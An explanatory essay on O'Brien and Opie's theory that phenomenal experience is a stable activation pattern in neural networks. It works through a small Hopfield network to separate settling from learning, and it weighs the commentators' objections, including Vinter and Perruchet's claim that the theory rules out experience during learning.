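# Network relaxation, learning and phenomenal experience

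## How networks settle and how they learn

Phenomenal experience is what it is like for a subject to be in some state, such as seeing red, feeling a pain or hearing traffic through a window. In *A connectionist theory of phenomenal experience*, O'Brien and Opie (1999) note that there is something it is like to read a printed sentence and feel the chair underneath, probably something it is like to be a dog, and surely nothing it is like to be a cappuccino or an oak tree. A theory of phenomenal experience has to explain this difference. Explaining how a brain tells red from green is not enough, because it leaves open whether the subject feels anything in the process.

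Some theories try to explain experience by how networks of neurons settle. O'Brien and Opie, two philosophers at the University of Adelaide, proposed that an experience is a stable pattern of activity in one of the brain's networks. Several psychologists replied in the same issue of *Behavioral and Brain Sciences*, and part of the debate that followed concerns two processes that are easy to confuse because both can end in a stable state. One is settling, in which a network's activity can stabilize within a fraction of a second, and the other is learning, in which its connections change over many inputs and may eventually stop changing. A network of four units is enough to show the difference.

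### Units, weights and loops

Connectionism is an approach to cognition that models mental processes with networks of many simple, neuron-like units. Each unit has an activation level, which is a number. Each connection has a weight, positive if one unit excites the other and negative if it inhibits it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Connectionism* gives the influence of one unit on another as the sender's activation level multiplied by the weight, so a sender at 1 with a weight of 0.02 contributes 0.02. The receiving unit adds up these contributions and takes a new level that depends on the sum. The levels of all the units over a short time make up the activation pattern. In a brain, the activation level corresponds to how fast a neuron fires and the weight to the effect of a synapse. O'Brien and Opie regard the units as idealised neurons, with the fine-grained chemistry left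 out.

In a feed-forward network, connections run one way, from input units to output units, and activity passes through once. A recurrent network has loops, so a unit's output can return through other units and change its own input. Relaxation is the process in which this activity keeps changing, with the weights held fixed, until it settles. If it does settle, the network has reached a stable state, an activation pattern that stays the same as long as the input does. An attractor is a stable state that nearby patterns move towards, and the patterns that lead to it form its basin of attraction.

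### Four units settling

*Neural networks and physical systems with emergent collective computational abilities* (Hopfield, 1982) describes a recurrent network simple enough to work through by hand. Every unit connects to every other unit but not to itself. Each unit's value is either 1 or −1 here (Hopfield mostly used 1 and 0, which makes the arithmetic clumsier). Units update one at a time, in random order. A unit becomes 1 if its summed input is above zero and −1 if it is below. To store a pattern, one sets the weight between each pair of units to the product of their values in that pattern.

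A network of four units can store the pattern A = (1, 1, −1, −1) in its weights. Units 1 and 2 have the same value in A, so the weight between them is 1, and the same goes for units 3 and 4. The other four pairs have opposite values, so their weights are −1. If the network starts at (1, 1, −1, 1), only unit 4 differs from A. Units 1 and 2 each send it −1. Unit 3 also sends −1, because its value is −1 and the weight is 1. In this starting state, units 1, 2 and 3 receive total inputs of 1, 1 and −1, which match the signs of their values, so none of them would flip even if it updated first. Unit 4 receives a total of −3, so it flips from 1 to −1 and the network reaches A. The four inputs are now 3, 3, −3 and −3, so no unit changes and relaxation is over.

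Hopfield attached to each pattern a quantity that physicists would recognise as an energy, though it has nothing to do with joules. For each pair of units, multiply the weight by the two values; add up the results; reverse the sign:

E = −Σ wᵢⱼ sᵢ sⱼ (each pair counted once)

Each pair lowers the energy by 1 if its values fit its weight and raises it by 1 if they conflict. At the start, the three pairs that include unit 4 are in conflict and the other three fit, so the energy is 0. After unit 4 flips, all six pairs fit and the energy is −6.

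One can picture the energies as a landscape in which relaxation always moves downhill and the stable states are the valley bottoms. This landscape has only sixteen points. A has energy −6, and so does its mirror image (−1, −1, 1, 1), because reversing every value leaves every product the same. The mirror image is therefore also stable, although nobody stored it. The eight patterns one flip away from A or its mirror image have energy 0, and the remaining six have energy 2.

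### What learning changes

Storing a second pattern, B, which is (1, −1, 1, −1), uses the same rule and adds the new products to the old weights. For four of the pairs, the two patterns give products with opposite signs, so the weights cancel to zero. Units 1 and 4 have opposite values in both patterns, as do units 2 and 3, so each of these pairs has a weight of −2.

The pattern (1, 1, 1, −1) differs from A only at unit 3 and from B only at unit 2. Started there, the network behaves differently before and after it has learned B:

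| Unit | Value at the start | Input with the weights for A | Input with the weights for A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | −2 |
| 3 | 1 | −3 | −2 |
| 4 | −1 | −1 | −2 |

With the weights for A alone, unit 3 is the only unit whose input opposes its value, so it flips whatever the order of updating, and the network settles into A. With the weights for both patterns, the inputs to units 2 and 3 both oppose their values, and the outcome depends on which of the two updates first. If unit 3 updates first, the network reaches A, and the input to unit 2 becomes 2, which keeps unit 2 from flipping. If unit 2 updates first, the network reaches B, and unit 3 keeps its value for the same reason. The energy falls from 0 to −4 either way. Hopfield saw the same behaviour in larger networks, where an ambiguous starting state led by chance to one of the stored patterns it most resembled.

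Unlike settling, which changed only the activity, learning changed the weights and therefore the patterns into which the network can settle. Before the network learned B, that pattern had an energy of 2, as high as any point in the landscape; now it lies at the bottom of a valley. Learning B also made A's valley shallower, raising its energy from −6 to −4. The original start, (1, 1, −1, 1), no longer always leads to A. If unit 1 updates before unit 4, the network ends in (−1, 1, −1, 1), the mirror image of B.

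Hopfield found that a network can hold about 0.15 patterns per unit before errors in recall become severe. With 100 units, 5 random patterns were almost always stable. With 15 patterns, only about half survived more or less intact, and with 500, none did. Some stable states don't match any pattern the network has learned. In networks of 30 units with 5 stored patterns, about 10 per cent of runs from random starts ended in stable states "of no obvious meaning". Any theory that gives stable states a special standing has to address such states.

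Hopfield's formula sets all the weights for a pattern at once. It follows a 1949 proposal by the neurophysiologist Donald Hebb that a connection grows stronger when the neurons at both ends are active together. Training usually goes in much smaller steps. Under the delta rule, another method that the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, each weight shifts by a small amount in proportion to the difference between an output unit's actual output and the correct output. A network may need several passes through its examples, and with 100 input units, 100 output units and 100 examples, each pass takes a million weight adjustments.

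While a recurrent network is training, each example can set off a relaxation, so the network can settle before training is complete. The four-unit network settled when it had learned A but not yet B, although it had fewer states to settle into.

### When a network is bound to settle

Hopfield proved that his network always comes to rest if the weights are symmetric, meaning that the weight from one unit to another equals the weight back, and the units update one at a time. A unit flips only when its input has the opposite sign to its value. Each flip lowers the energy by twice the size of the input, which is why an input of −3 brought a fall of 6. Since there are only finitely many patterns, the energy cannot keep falling forever, and the flips must stop. The proof does not depend on training, so it also holds for random weights, provided they are symmetric.

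A network with asymmetric weights is not guaranteed to settle. For example, suppose unit 1 excites unit 2 with a weight of 1, and unit 2 inhibits unit 1 with a weight of −1. Unit 2 then copies unit 1, while unit 1 takes the opposite value to unit 2. No pattern satisfies both rules, so the pair cycles through all four of its patterns forever.

Updating all the units at once can also prevent settling. Suppose the four-unit network with the weights for A and B starts again at (1, 1, 1, −1). Units 2 and 3 flip together, which gives (1, −1, −1, −1). At the next step both receive an input of 2 and flip back, and the cycle repeats. *On the Convergence Properties of the Hopfield Model* (1990) proves that a network with symmetric weights, updated this way, always ends up either in a stable state or alternating between two patterns. With arbitrary weights, the length of a cycle can grow exponentially.

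Brains do not meet the conditions that guarantee settling. Rolls (2021), in *Attractor cortical neurodynamics, schizophrenia, and depression*, puts the chance of a connection between even nearby pyramidal cells, the excitatory neurons in these cortical models, at 4 to 10 per cent, so many connections will run in only one direction. But a network without the guarantee may still settle. When Hopfield gave 30 units random weights with no symmetry, the most common outcome was a stable state, and fifty runs with one such set of weights all finished in one of two or three end states. Occasionally the network fell into a simple cycle or wandered chaotically near a single pattern. Other recurrent networks do not settle. Clark and Abbott (2023), in *Theory of Coupled Neuronal-Synaptic Dynamics*, build on an earlier result that large random networks become chaotic once their weights vary strongly enough.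 Researchers therefore have to study a particular brain circuit to find out whether it settles.

"Stable" also has a looser meaning in a brain than in Hopfield's mathematics. Real neurons fire at irregular moments, and this noise can knock a network out of one basin and into another. Rolls therefore measures an attractor's stability by the average time the network stays in its basin. In simulations of 500 neurons, a brief cue could trigger firing that continued after the cue ended, as short-term memory requires, but on some trials noise alone ended the firing.

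### Milliseconds and minutes

According to O'Donnell's *Nonlinear slow-timescale mechanisms in synaptic plasticity* (2023), the electrical activity of neurons changes over 1 to 100 milliseconds, whereas an animal's behaviour during learning unfolds over seconds to minutes. Storing a change in a synapse for the long term takes hours to days. A single pairing of spikes in two neurons rarely produces a lasting change, so experimenters usually repeat the pairing tens or hundreds of times. The duration of stimulation also matters. In slices of hippocampus, five pulses can strengthen a synapse lastingly when spread over 200 milliseconds, but not when delivered within 40 milliseconds.

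Settling has to be far quicker than that to be useful in perception. *Short-Term Attractive Tilt Aftereffects Predicted by a Recurrent Network Model* points out that primates move their eyes two to three times a second, so the visual system gets a new input every few hundred milliseconds. A visual network that took longer to settle would still be settling when the next input arrived. O'Brien and Opie think relaxation takes milliseconds and suppose that a real neural network can pass through many stable states per second.

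Because of this gap, modellers can hold the weights fixed while they study activity. *Stochastic Models of Neural Plasticity* (2021) justifies separating the two time scales on the ground that the exact timing of spikes has only a slow and delayed effect on long-term synaptic strength. The separation is not perfect, because short-term plasticity alters synapses at the same pace as the spikes themselves. Clark and Abbott consider the usual division between fast and slow plasticity "little more than a convention".

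Their own model lets activity and weights change together. Each weight has a fixed random part and a changing part, which grows when the two neurons are active together and otherwise decays. In their main example, the changing part decays only two and a half times as slowly as the neurons' activity. When this plasticity is strong enough, the network's activity can wander chaotically yet always be close to a stable state. When the plasticity stops, the activity flows into that state and stays there. When it restarts, the wandering resumes, because the changing weights keep undermining the state the neurons would otherwise settle into. This is a result about a mathematical model, not a finding about the cortex. Still, it shows that relaxation with fixed weights is an idealisation that works well only where synapses change slowly.

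Wolters and Phaf, two of the psychologists who replied to O'Brien and Opie in 1999, thought that a network in the brain might need to settle into a stable state for a person to experience something, but that something further has to be done with that state. Vinter and Perruchet objected that O'Brien and Opie's theory implied that experience is absent while a network is being trained. They thought it obvious that experience is present then, for instance when a listener hears a stream of speech in a language not yet learned.

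## Experience as a stable pattern of activity

A brain represents far more at any moment than its owner experiences, and a theory of experience has to explain the difference. O'Brien and Opie distinguish two kinds of explanation. One kind, a process theory, explains experience by what the brain does with its representations. Their example is the psychologist Bernard Baars's global workspace model, in which many specialised processors work unconsciously in parallel and compete for access to a central exchange. The exchange can broadcast only a few messages at once, and the subject experiences the ones it broadcasts. In this model, two representations of a ringing phone could be physically alike, but the subject would hear only the one that the brain broadcast.

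A vehicle theory explains experience by what the representations are. A subject hears the phone because of the physical make-up of the representation, whatever happens to it next. O'Brien and Opie defend such a theory. They admit that one could combine the two approaches, but they would wait until each has been explored alone.

Vehicle theories were rare in 1999, and O'Brien and Opie attribute this to two influences. One was a set of experiments that seemed to show people representing things they did not experience, though O'Brien and Opie think the methods were too weak to prove this. The other was classicism, the view that thinking consists of manipulating symbols, as a conventional computer does. Their argument against a classical vehicle theory depends on the different ways a system can hold information.

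### Symbols and weights

They take their categories from a 1982 paper by the philosopher Daniel Dennett and illustrate them with a Turing machine, an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape. The symbols on the tape are explicit representations, because each is a distinct physical object with a meaning and the machine has a mechanism for reading it. Information is potentially explicit if the machine could write it down but has not yet done so. A machine with 17 and 25 on its tape and a procedure for addition holds 42 in this way. Information is tacit if it lies in the machine's basic operations. The machine could keep many of its instructions on the tape, but never all of them, since something has to carry out the written ones. (Dennett also had a category for whatever follows logically from the explicit symbols. O'Brien and Opie drop it, because a consequence that no mechanism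 can derive has no effects.)

O'Brien and Opie argue that a classicist cannot hold the obvious vehicle theory, which equates experience with explicit representation and leaves the other two categories to the unconscious. The number 42 affects nothing until the machine writes it down, so under this theory tacit information would have to account for every unconscious influence on thought. But a decision relies on many beliefs that never come to mind, and these beliefs have to combine to produce it. In a classical system, only explicit symbols can combine in this way. Classicists therefore need many unconscious symbols, and something other than explicitness to distinguish them from the conscious ones.

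Thomas and Atkinson, two psychologists who commented on the article, suggested that there might be two types of explicit symbol, only one of which is conscious. O'Brien and Opie answered that the types known to computer science and psychology differ in how a system uses them, so this would still be a process theory. That is a fair answer about the known types, but it does not rule out a physical difference between symbols that nobody has yet described.

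O'Brien and Opie count a stable activation pattern in a neural network as an explicit representation. The other patterns the network could produce are potentially explicit, and the network stores them in its connection weights. The weights also determine how activity spreads between units, so they are the network's basic operations. The potentially explicit and the tacit therefore coincide, and stored information can affect what a network does without first becoming explicit.

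In the four-unit network that learned patterns A and B, for example, the weights that store B change the inputs to the units even in a run that ends in A. The network's memory of B therefore affects the process without becoming an activation pattern. None of these weights belongs to B alone, since the −2 between units 1 and 4 stores A just as much.

Because O'Brien and Opie attribute unconscious influences to the weights, they can equate experience with the explicit patterns. They describe experiences as "stable states in a sea of unconscious causal activity".

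The philosopher Hugh Clapin doubted that weights are any less explicit than activity, since they are physical structures in the right place and the network uses them whenever an input arrives. A compact disc stores all the instruments of an orchestra in one overlapping code, and he saw no reason to deny that it represents the music explicitly. In his view, activation patterns stand out only because more parts of the system can use them, and a theory based on that difference would again be a process theory. O'Brien and Opie replied that they use "explicit" more strictly than Dennett did, requiring each explicit item to have physical resources of its own. A network can be in only one activation pattern at a time, whereas its weights hold all its memories at once. This requirement keeps the criterion physical, as a vehicle theory requires, but it also makes the theory harder to motivate, because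 it isn't obvious why information stored separately should feel like anything when information stored in an overlapping code does not.

### Why only stable patterns

O'Brien and Opie call a pattern stable when the neurons in a network are "firing simultaneously at a constant rate". They think that an experience is such a pattern, in the sense that water is H₂O, and not something the pattern causes or merely accompanies.

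They give several reasons for requiring stability. In their view, activity in a settling network changes too fast to form a determinate pattern that could carry a fixed meaning. They also point to dreamless sleep, in which neurons keep firing at random although the sleeper experiences nothing, which would be hard to explain if experience required only activity. Dreams, on their account, do consist of stable patterns. Finally, stable states let networks communicate, because one network's output is another's input and a network cannot finish settling while its input keeps changing. They add that a stable pattern would still be an experience if it had no effect on any other network, since otherwise their theory would be a process theory.

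The claim that an unsettled network has no determinate pattern is too strong. Every pattern the four-unit network passes through is as definite as the one it stops in. Jürgen Schröder gave the example of a fruit-classifying network. On its way to "strawberry", its output might pass through "raspberry", or through something halfway between a strawberry and an apple. Each of these outputs has a coherent interpretation. The psychologists Cleeremans and Jiménez added that in many connectionist models a network starts processing its input before that input has settled, so unstable patterns have effects too.

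O'Brien and Opie's reply included a theory of how patterns get their meaning. They discussed NETtalk, a network that learned to turn written English into speech sounds. After training, the patterns over its 80 hidden units, which lie between input and output, varied systematically with the correspondences between letters and sounds. They suggest that a pattern represents something because the relations among a network's possible patterns mirror the relations among the things represented. They hold that only a stable pattern can represent something in this way. But a passing pattern is also closer to some of the network's patterns than to others, so it seems to have a place in the same structure. Their argument from sleep is stronger, provided that the firing in dreamless sleep is as disordered as they suppose.

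### Many experiences at once

The brain contains hundreds or perhaps thousands of specialised networks, and many of them can be in a stable state at once. If each stable pattern is an experience, a person's experience at any instant is a sum of many small experiences that arise in different places. O'Brien and Opie compare this to a multitrack recording, in which each instrument has its own track. They contrast this view with the philosopher Paul Churchland's proposal that a content becomes conscious only as part of a loop through one structure in the thalamus, deep in the brain.

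O'Brien and Opie's best evidence comes from brain damage that removes one element of experience and leaves the rest. The neuroscientist Semir Zeki described a woman who lost the ability to see motion after damage to an area outside the primary visual cortex. Tea looked frozen as she poured it, and she couldn't tell when to stop because she didn't see the level rise. She could still perceive movement by sound or touch, and the rest of her vision seemed normal. O'Brien and Opie conclude that the brain generates each element of experience at the site where damage abolishes it. The evidence is consistent with that conclusion but doesn't establish it, because the damage would have the same effect if the area only supplied motion signals to a central system.

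The theory also accounts for abstract experiences, such as understanding speech. A French speaker and an English speaker who listen to the news in French hear the same sounds, but only the French speaker has the experience of understanding them. O'Brien and Opie assign simple elements of experience, such as colours, to networks close to the senses, and understanding to networks that receive input from many others.

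They then have to explain why the sum of these experiences seems unified. They suggest that sights and sounds seem simultaneous because the patterns occur simultaneously. Colour and shape seem to belong to one object because each pattern also represents a location, and the locations match. They offer two ideas about why all the experiences belong to one person: people tell themselves a continuous story about their lives, and the different senses present the world from a single point in space.

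The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel rejected both explanations. To weave experiences into one story, a person must already have them all, so the story cannot unite them. And if a fetus is conscious shortly before birth, its experiences and its mother's have nearly the same location but belong to two subjects. These objections seem right. Schwitzgebel suggested that O'Brien and Opie could appeal instead to the access that parts of one brain have to each other's information. Experience would then depend on vehicles, and its unity on processes. This position is coherent but less simple than the original.

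### Earlier proposals

O'Brien and Opie quote several predecessors who linked experience to stable states. David Rumelhart and colleagues, who helped to found connectionism, wrote in 1986 that relatively stable states dominate the contents of consciousness. They tied those contents to the average activity of a large set of units over a few hundred milliseconds. When a network settles quickly, the average is close to the stable state. When it settles slowly, the average covers a series of changing patterns, and the person still experiences something, so on this account experience does not require stability. If the four-unit network spent half of such a period at (1, 1, −1, 1) and half at A, the average would be (1, 1, −1, 0), a pattern that the network was never in.

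Paul Smolensky, another early connectionist, held in 1988 that conscious contents reflect only patterns that extend over large regions of a network and last a relatively long time. He said explicitly that stability is not enough. By his standard, a small network that settled on its own would contribute nothing to experience.

The philosopher Dan Lloyd came closest to O'Brien and Opie's view. In 1995 he identified conscious states with activation patterns and the unconscious with the dispositions stored in the weights, but he did not require the patterns to be stable. A year later he considered limiting the claim to hidden units, which would exclude input-layer activity. O'Brien and Opie went further than any of these writers by making stability both necessary and sufficient for experience. Most objections dispute either its necessity or its sufficiency.

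### Stable states and the flow of experience

George Reeke, who models neural systems, thought the requirement of stability should be abandoned for the sole reason that experience seems to flow, while a series of stable states does not. Lloyd recalled William James's comparison of the stream of consciousness to the life of a bird, which alternates between flights and perchings. O'Brien and Opie treat only the perchings as conscious. Lloyd asked about a brain state that changes slowly but in a steady direction, and suggested that the flights might be conscious but hard to remember or report.

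O'Brien and Opie answer that stable states follow one another so fast that we may experience the sequence as a continuous stream. Speed alone does not explain this. On their theory, only the network's unconscious settling occurs between stable states, and a rapid series of separate experiences is not yet an experience of continuity. They could give a better answer with an argument they use elsewhere. The brain does not need green neurons to represent grass, and it need not change smoothly to represent smooth change. A network that specialises in motion could represent a movement with a stable pattern. The case of Zeki's patient, who saw a static cup where others see tea rising, suggests that the impression of motion has its own source. With this addition, the theory can explain why experience seems to flow.

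Reeke also objected that a stable signal carries no information. That is true of a signal that could never have been different. But when a network settles into one of a hundred possible states, that state carries information to the next network, even if it stays the same for fifty milliseconds.

In *What's new here?*, Mangan questioned whether settling always produces experience. Connectionist networks generally yield the most information when they settle completely. If settling always produces experience, he argued, then all the networks that work unconsciously must stop short of settling completely and lose that advantage. He saw no evidence that they do, and thought that O'Brien and Opie's whole theory depended on this point. Mangan had himself defended a vehicle theory, but his allows for experience in networks that have not fully settled.

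They do not have to accept that so many networks work unconsciously. They say that people experience much more at any moment than theorists have usually supposed, and a defender could add that the networks Mangan had in mind settle and contribute to experience. The difficulty would then be to explain networks whose contents nobody seems to experience, such as those in the eye.

### How long a pattern has to last

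Schröder noticed that O'Brien and Opie's definition of stability mentions no time scale. Any activity looks constant over a short enough interval, so every pattern would count as stable at that scale. The usual definition of a stable state assumes a constant input, which a brain rarely has. If a network's output changes, the network may not have settled, or it may have settled and be following its changing input to the next stable state. Defining a stable pattern as one that lets the next network become stable would be circular.

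Part of the answer is that a firing rate has no value at an instant, because it is a number of spikes over a stretch of time. A neuron that fires 50 times a second leaves 20 milliseconds between spikes, so detecting two equal intervals takes at least three spikes, or 40 milliseconds. The relevant time scale must therefore be tens of milliseconds or longer. It must also be well below a second for a network to pass through many stable states in a second. So Schröder's worry that every pattern would be stable is unfounded.

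Another question is how constant the firing rate has to be. Real neurons fire irregularly, so an exact standard would exclude almost all of them. Daniel Gilman of the US National Institute of Mental Health pointed out that under a loose standard, an idle network firing at its usual background rate would count as stable and therefore as conscious. Dennett and Westbury added that a network can also be stable by repeating a complicated cycle, which no snapshot would reveal. For example, a Hopfield network whose units all update at once can alternate between two patterns forever. O'Brien and Opie's definition excludes such cycles.

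Thomas and Atkinson asked what a pattern has to be stable enough for. If it must last long enough for another network to use it, the theory becomes partly a process theory. If it must last long enough to be conscious, the theory reduces to the claim that conscious states are conscious. Researchers could avoid both problems by measuring how steady the firing is when people do and do not experience something, and adopting the threshold that separates the two. Until somebody finds such a threshold, the theory makes no definite prediction about borderline cases.

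### The retina and reflexes

Even with a time scale, stability may be too easy to achieve. Gilman thought that reflexes and the earliest stages of perception would be excellent candidates for consciousness under this theory, because they behave so consistently. He asked whether experience might arise in the retina. He also asked whether a network of 28 cells kept alive in a dish would be conscious if it settled, and what it would be conscious of.

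His argument about reflexes confuses consistency with stability. A reflex is consistent because its weights lead it to give the same response to the same stimulus on different occasions. O'Brien and Opie instead require a steady pattern of firing on a single occasion, which a fast reflex may never produce.

The retina is a more serious problem. The pauses between eye movements give it ample time to form a steady response to a still scene. The philosopher Robert Van Gulick objected that such a response would represent the light falling on a patch of the retina, and that nobody experiences this, since people see objects such as cups and faces. He thought that even the most generous view of what is conscious could not include what the retina represents.

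O'Brien and Opie say that networks near the senses supply the simplest elements of experience, and that people experience much that they are not attending to, such as the pressure of a chair. But anyone can notice the pressure of a chair by attending to it, whereas no one can notice the state of their retina this way. To save the theory, one must either show that the retina never reaches a stable state, which is a question for physiologists, or accept that the retina has experiences its owner can never notice or report. The computer scientist Drew McDermott observed that the theory allows most of our experiences to be like this, and he called the possibility bizarre. It is at least untestable, since nothing the person said or did could count as evidence of such experiences. This is the strongest objection to the claim that stability is sufficient.

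Other commentators, including Wolters and Phaf, wanted to add a condition about how the brain then uses its settled states. O'Brien and Opie refused, partly because they think an experience must cause later processing and cannot consist in it. Van Gulick doubted that the two kinds of theory can be separated, arguing that physical differences between representations matter mainly because they let the brain use those representations differently.

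### From correlation to identity

The philosophers van Heuveln and Dietrich argued that even if every stable pattern came with an experience, and every experience with a stable pattern, it would not follow that they are the same thing. For example, whenever a driver turns the steering wheel to the left, the car goes left. These are two separate events, even though they share a direction and a law connects them.

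They also argued that experiences and patterns must differ because scientists can observe the patterns in someone else's brain, but nobody can observe that person's experiences. This argument fails because one can know a thing in one way and not in another. Somebody who watches Clark Kent at his desk is watching Superman without knowing it. Similarly, a scientist who recorded a stable pattern might be recording an experience without being able to tell what the experience is like.

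O'Brien and Opie need more than correlation to support their claim that experience is identical to stable patterns of activity. They point out that people can distinguish at least 10,000 colours, and that these form an ordered system in which orange, for example, lies between red and yellow. Each possible pattern of activity in a network corresponds to a point in a space with one dimension for each neuron. Similar colours would correspond to neighbouring points, and red and green to points far apart. The difference between a colour and a sound would be a difference between two such spaces, which vary in their number of dimensions and in how the neurons connect. They argue that the more of the structure of experience this scheme explains, the harder it should become to imagine the patterns without the experience. Similarly, they say, people could easily imagine a particle overtaking a beam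 of light before they understood relativity, but anyone who knows a little physics can see that the idea makes no sense.

Velmans, a psychologist at Goldsmiths in London, accepted that the two structures might match but denied that a match would prove identity. He imagined an artificial network with a space unlike that of any human sense. He argued that someone could know the exact shape of this space and still have no idea what the network experienced, so an experience must be more than the shape of a space. He preferred a dual-aspect theory, in which the brain state and the experience carry the same information in two forms, one known from outside and the other from within.

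Velmans's example shows that we can know the structure and remain ignorant of the experience. This does not settle whether the experience is something extra, and the Superman case suggests caution. But Velmans's alternative explains the matching structures as well as identity does, so more evidence of the same kind, however detailed, would not favour either view. O'Brien and Opie can argue that identity is simpler, since it posits one thing where Velmans has two aspects to relate. They cannot yet show why a stable pattern should feel like anything, and they concede that on this question their theory may be no better off than its rivals. Their hope that the gap will close as science advances is reasonable as a research programme, but it does not yet answer the objection.

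### Simulated and physical networks

Researchers usually study connectionist networks by simulating them on ordinary computers. O'Brien and Opie say that no experience occurs when a simulated network settles. In a brain, a stable pattern is a physical object made of connected neurons that each fire at a certain rate. A computer running a simulation keeps a list of numbers that describes those rates and updates the list step by step. They say that this list is not an activation pattern, just as a simulated hurricane is not a hurricane.

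This baffled Dennett and Westbury, who saw no reason why the stability of a simulated network should matter less than that of a real one. On a process theory they would have a point, since a simulation can reproduce how states lead to other states. On a vehicle theory, experience depends on the physical object, which the simulation lacks. The argument against simulations is therefore valid if the vehicle theory is true, but it does not independently support that theory. O'Brien and Opie also mention that simulations run much more slowly than real networks. This adds little, because a faster computer would remove the difference and still hold only a list of numbers.

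Another commentator, the computer scientist Joseph O'Rourke, pointed out that the computer's memory also contains stable physical patterns, as bits spread over its chips. O'Brien and Opie can reply that these are the wrong kind of pattern, because the bits that encode one unit's level do not excite or inhibit those that encode another's the way neurons do. Instead, a program reads the numbers, does the arithmetic and writes the results back.

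The same reasoning allows for experience in some artificial networks. O'Brien and Opie require the parts of a real network to be physically connected and each to have a property, such as a firing rate, that varies continuously. Electronic parts with varying voltages could meet these requirements. McDermott raised an intermediate case, a network of many small digital computers that each simulate one neuron and send signals to the others. Its connections would be real but its units simulated, and the 1999 article does not make clear whether it would count as a real network.

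The psychologists Perner and Dienes thought everyone would agree that a settled network of electronic chips is no more conscious than a thermostat, and asked what difference replacing the chips with neurons would make. The theory does not lead to panpsychism, the view that everything has some experience, although Cleeremans and Jiménez feared it would. A stone has no network whose patterns represent anything, but a version of NETtalk built from electronic parts would have one. O'Brien and Opie state their hypothesis only for networks made of neurons, but none of their reasons for excluding simulations would exclude that machine.

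## Whether experience is present during training

Vinter and Perruchet, two psychologists in Dijon, agreed with a good deal of the theory they criticised. They had come to similar views through experiments on implicit learning, in which people become sensitive to the structure of some material without using any deliberate strategy to learn it. In their 1999 commentary, *What about consciousness during learning?*, they compared unconscious processes and conscious representations to the two sides of a sheet of paper, which never overlap and never come apart. They accepted that unconscious processes produce the representations that people experience. They did not accept that each of these is a stable pattern in a network, and their argument runs as follows:

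1. According to O'Brien and Opie, an experience is a stable activation pattern.
2. A network has a stable pattern only when training is over and it links inputs to outputs in a coherent way.
3. During learning, each new input changes the weights, so the network has not yet reached that condition.
4. The theory therefore implies that there is no experience during learning.
5. But a person who hears an unknown language experiences the speech from the first syllable, long before being able to divide it into words.
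6. The theory is therefore wrong.

The conclusion follows from the premises, and step 5 is hard to deny. Step 2 is the weak point. Vinter and Perruchet presented it as an inference because they thought the article had not clearly defined "stable".

### Two meanings of "stable"

O'Brien and Opie replied that their hypothesis is synchronic, meaning it concerns a network's activity at a particular time. Vinter and Perruchet had read "stable" diachronically, as describing a network whose weights have settled after a long period of change.

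A network's activity and its weights can each be stable without the other. The four-unit network settled into pattern A before it had learned B, so its activity was stable although its training was unfinished. In the pair of units where one excites the other and is inhibited in return, the weights never change but the activity cycles forever.

The 1999 article contains good evidence for the synchronic reading. It mentions many stable states per second, and no network finishes training several times a second. Its example of an English speaker listening to the news in French is also very close to the case Vinter and Perruchet raised against the theory. Their reading would also have a much worse consequence than the one they drew. Synapses keep changing throughout life, so if experience occurred only once the weights stopped changing, adults would hardly ever experience anything.

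The misunderstanding is easy to explain, though, because the article introduces stable patterns as something a network can be taught to produce and says little about the network during training. O'Brien and Opie admitted that they should have said more about learning.

Vinter and Perruchet's example mixes the two meanings. They wrote that the activity of a simple recurrent network, which Jeffrey Elman described in 1990, would be fully stabilised once the network had learned to segment speech. But this network does not relax. It receives one letter or sound at a time and updates once before the next arrives. In that update, its hidden units combine the new input with a copy of their previous activity levels, and its output units predict the next input. Training reduces the prediction errors, which tend to be largest where a new word begins, and this is how the network comes to mark word boundaries.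 The weights may eventually stop changing, but the hidden pattern still changes with every input and does not settle to a fixed point before or after training.

The example is therefore not evidence that settling comes at the end of learning. But it raises a difficulty for O'Brien and Opie, who suggest that simple reflexes may use networks that go from input to output in one cycle, with no stable pattern in between. If that is also true of Elman's network, it would have no experiences however well trained it was. Yet they also describe NETtalk, the network that turns written English into speech sounds, as working in a single step, and they treat the patterns over its hidden units as a model of how patterns acquire meaning. Perhaps a physical network could hold such a pattern steady until the next input came. Whether a physical version of Elman's network had experiences would then depend on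 how long each sound lasted, not on its training.

### How an experience could help to change the weights

Vinter and Perruchet also objected that even if experience appeared at the end of learning, it would be only a result of it, whereas they thought that early conscious representations help to form later and better ones. O'Brien and Opie responded by adopting most of their critics' account of implicit learning and translating it into their own terms.

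Suppose that an English speaker starts to learn French. At first, mechanisms she already has, innate or learned, cut the stream of sound into small units. These units make up her experience of the language, and O'Brien and Opie propose that each is a stable activation pattern. As she hears more French, the patterns help change the weights. The networks then settle into different patterns, so she starts to experience different units. She might initially hear "bon" and "jour" as separate sounds, and some weeks later hear "bonjour" as one word. O'Brien and Opie add in a note that hierarchy is important in both accounts. Units formed at one stage can be combined into larger ones, much as networks far from the senses take their input from networks closer to the senses.

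This answers the argument as Vinter and Perruchet stated it. A network settles much faster than its weights undergo lasting change, so each stage of learning has its own stable states, whether or not training ever ends.

The reply is less secure on how experience contributes to learning. O'Brien and Opie say that stable signalling between networks is "surely vital to the modification of connection weights", but cite no evidence. Some learning rules require a network to settle before its weights change, but Elman's network can adjust its weights after a single update, and in Clark and Abbott's model the weights change while activity is still unsettled. O'Brien and Opie could make the weaker claim that stable patterns are one cause of weight changes. This would give experience a part in learning but leave open how large a part, since unsettled activity might cause much of the change without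 any experience.

### Networks that "have already been trained"

After explaining how experience and learning shape each other, O'Brien and Opie sum up their hypothesis by saying that experiences are identical to "stable activation in networks that have already been trained". This wording is unfortunate because, taken literally, it restores step 4 of the argument they have just answered.

They can hardly mean that training must be complete, since a few sentences earlier they describe the units produced at each stage as conscious. They may mean that a network needs some training before it can have experiences. This would cover the listener in step 5, whose auditory networks have had years of practice with other sounds, but not a network at the beginning of its first training. It also leaves open how much training is enough.

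Treating training as a requirement for experience in its own right also conflicts with the rest of the theory. Two networks could have the same kind of neurons and exactly the same connections and weights, even if one acquired its weights through training and the other by an extraordinary accident. Given the same input, they would settle into the same pattern of activity. O'Brien and Opie hold that experience is an intrinsic physical property of the activity in a network, and the two networks do not differ in any such property, so if one has an experience, the other does too. Training can therefore matter only because it tends to produce suitable weights, which genes or, in principle, luck could also produce.

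Weights cannot be suitable just because they let the network settle, since Hopfield's proof implies that a network that has learned nothing can have stable states. O'Brien and Opie need either something that distinguishes such states from those of a trained network or a reason to think that both are experiences. Their theory of content is the obvious place to look.

### What an untrained network would represent

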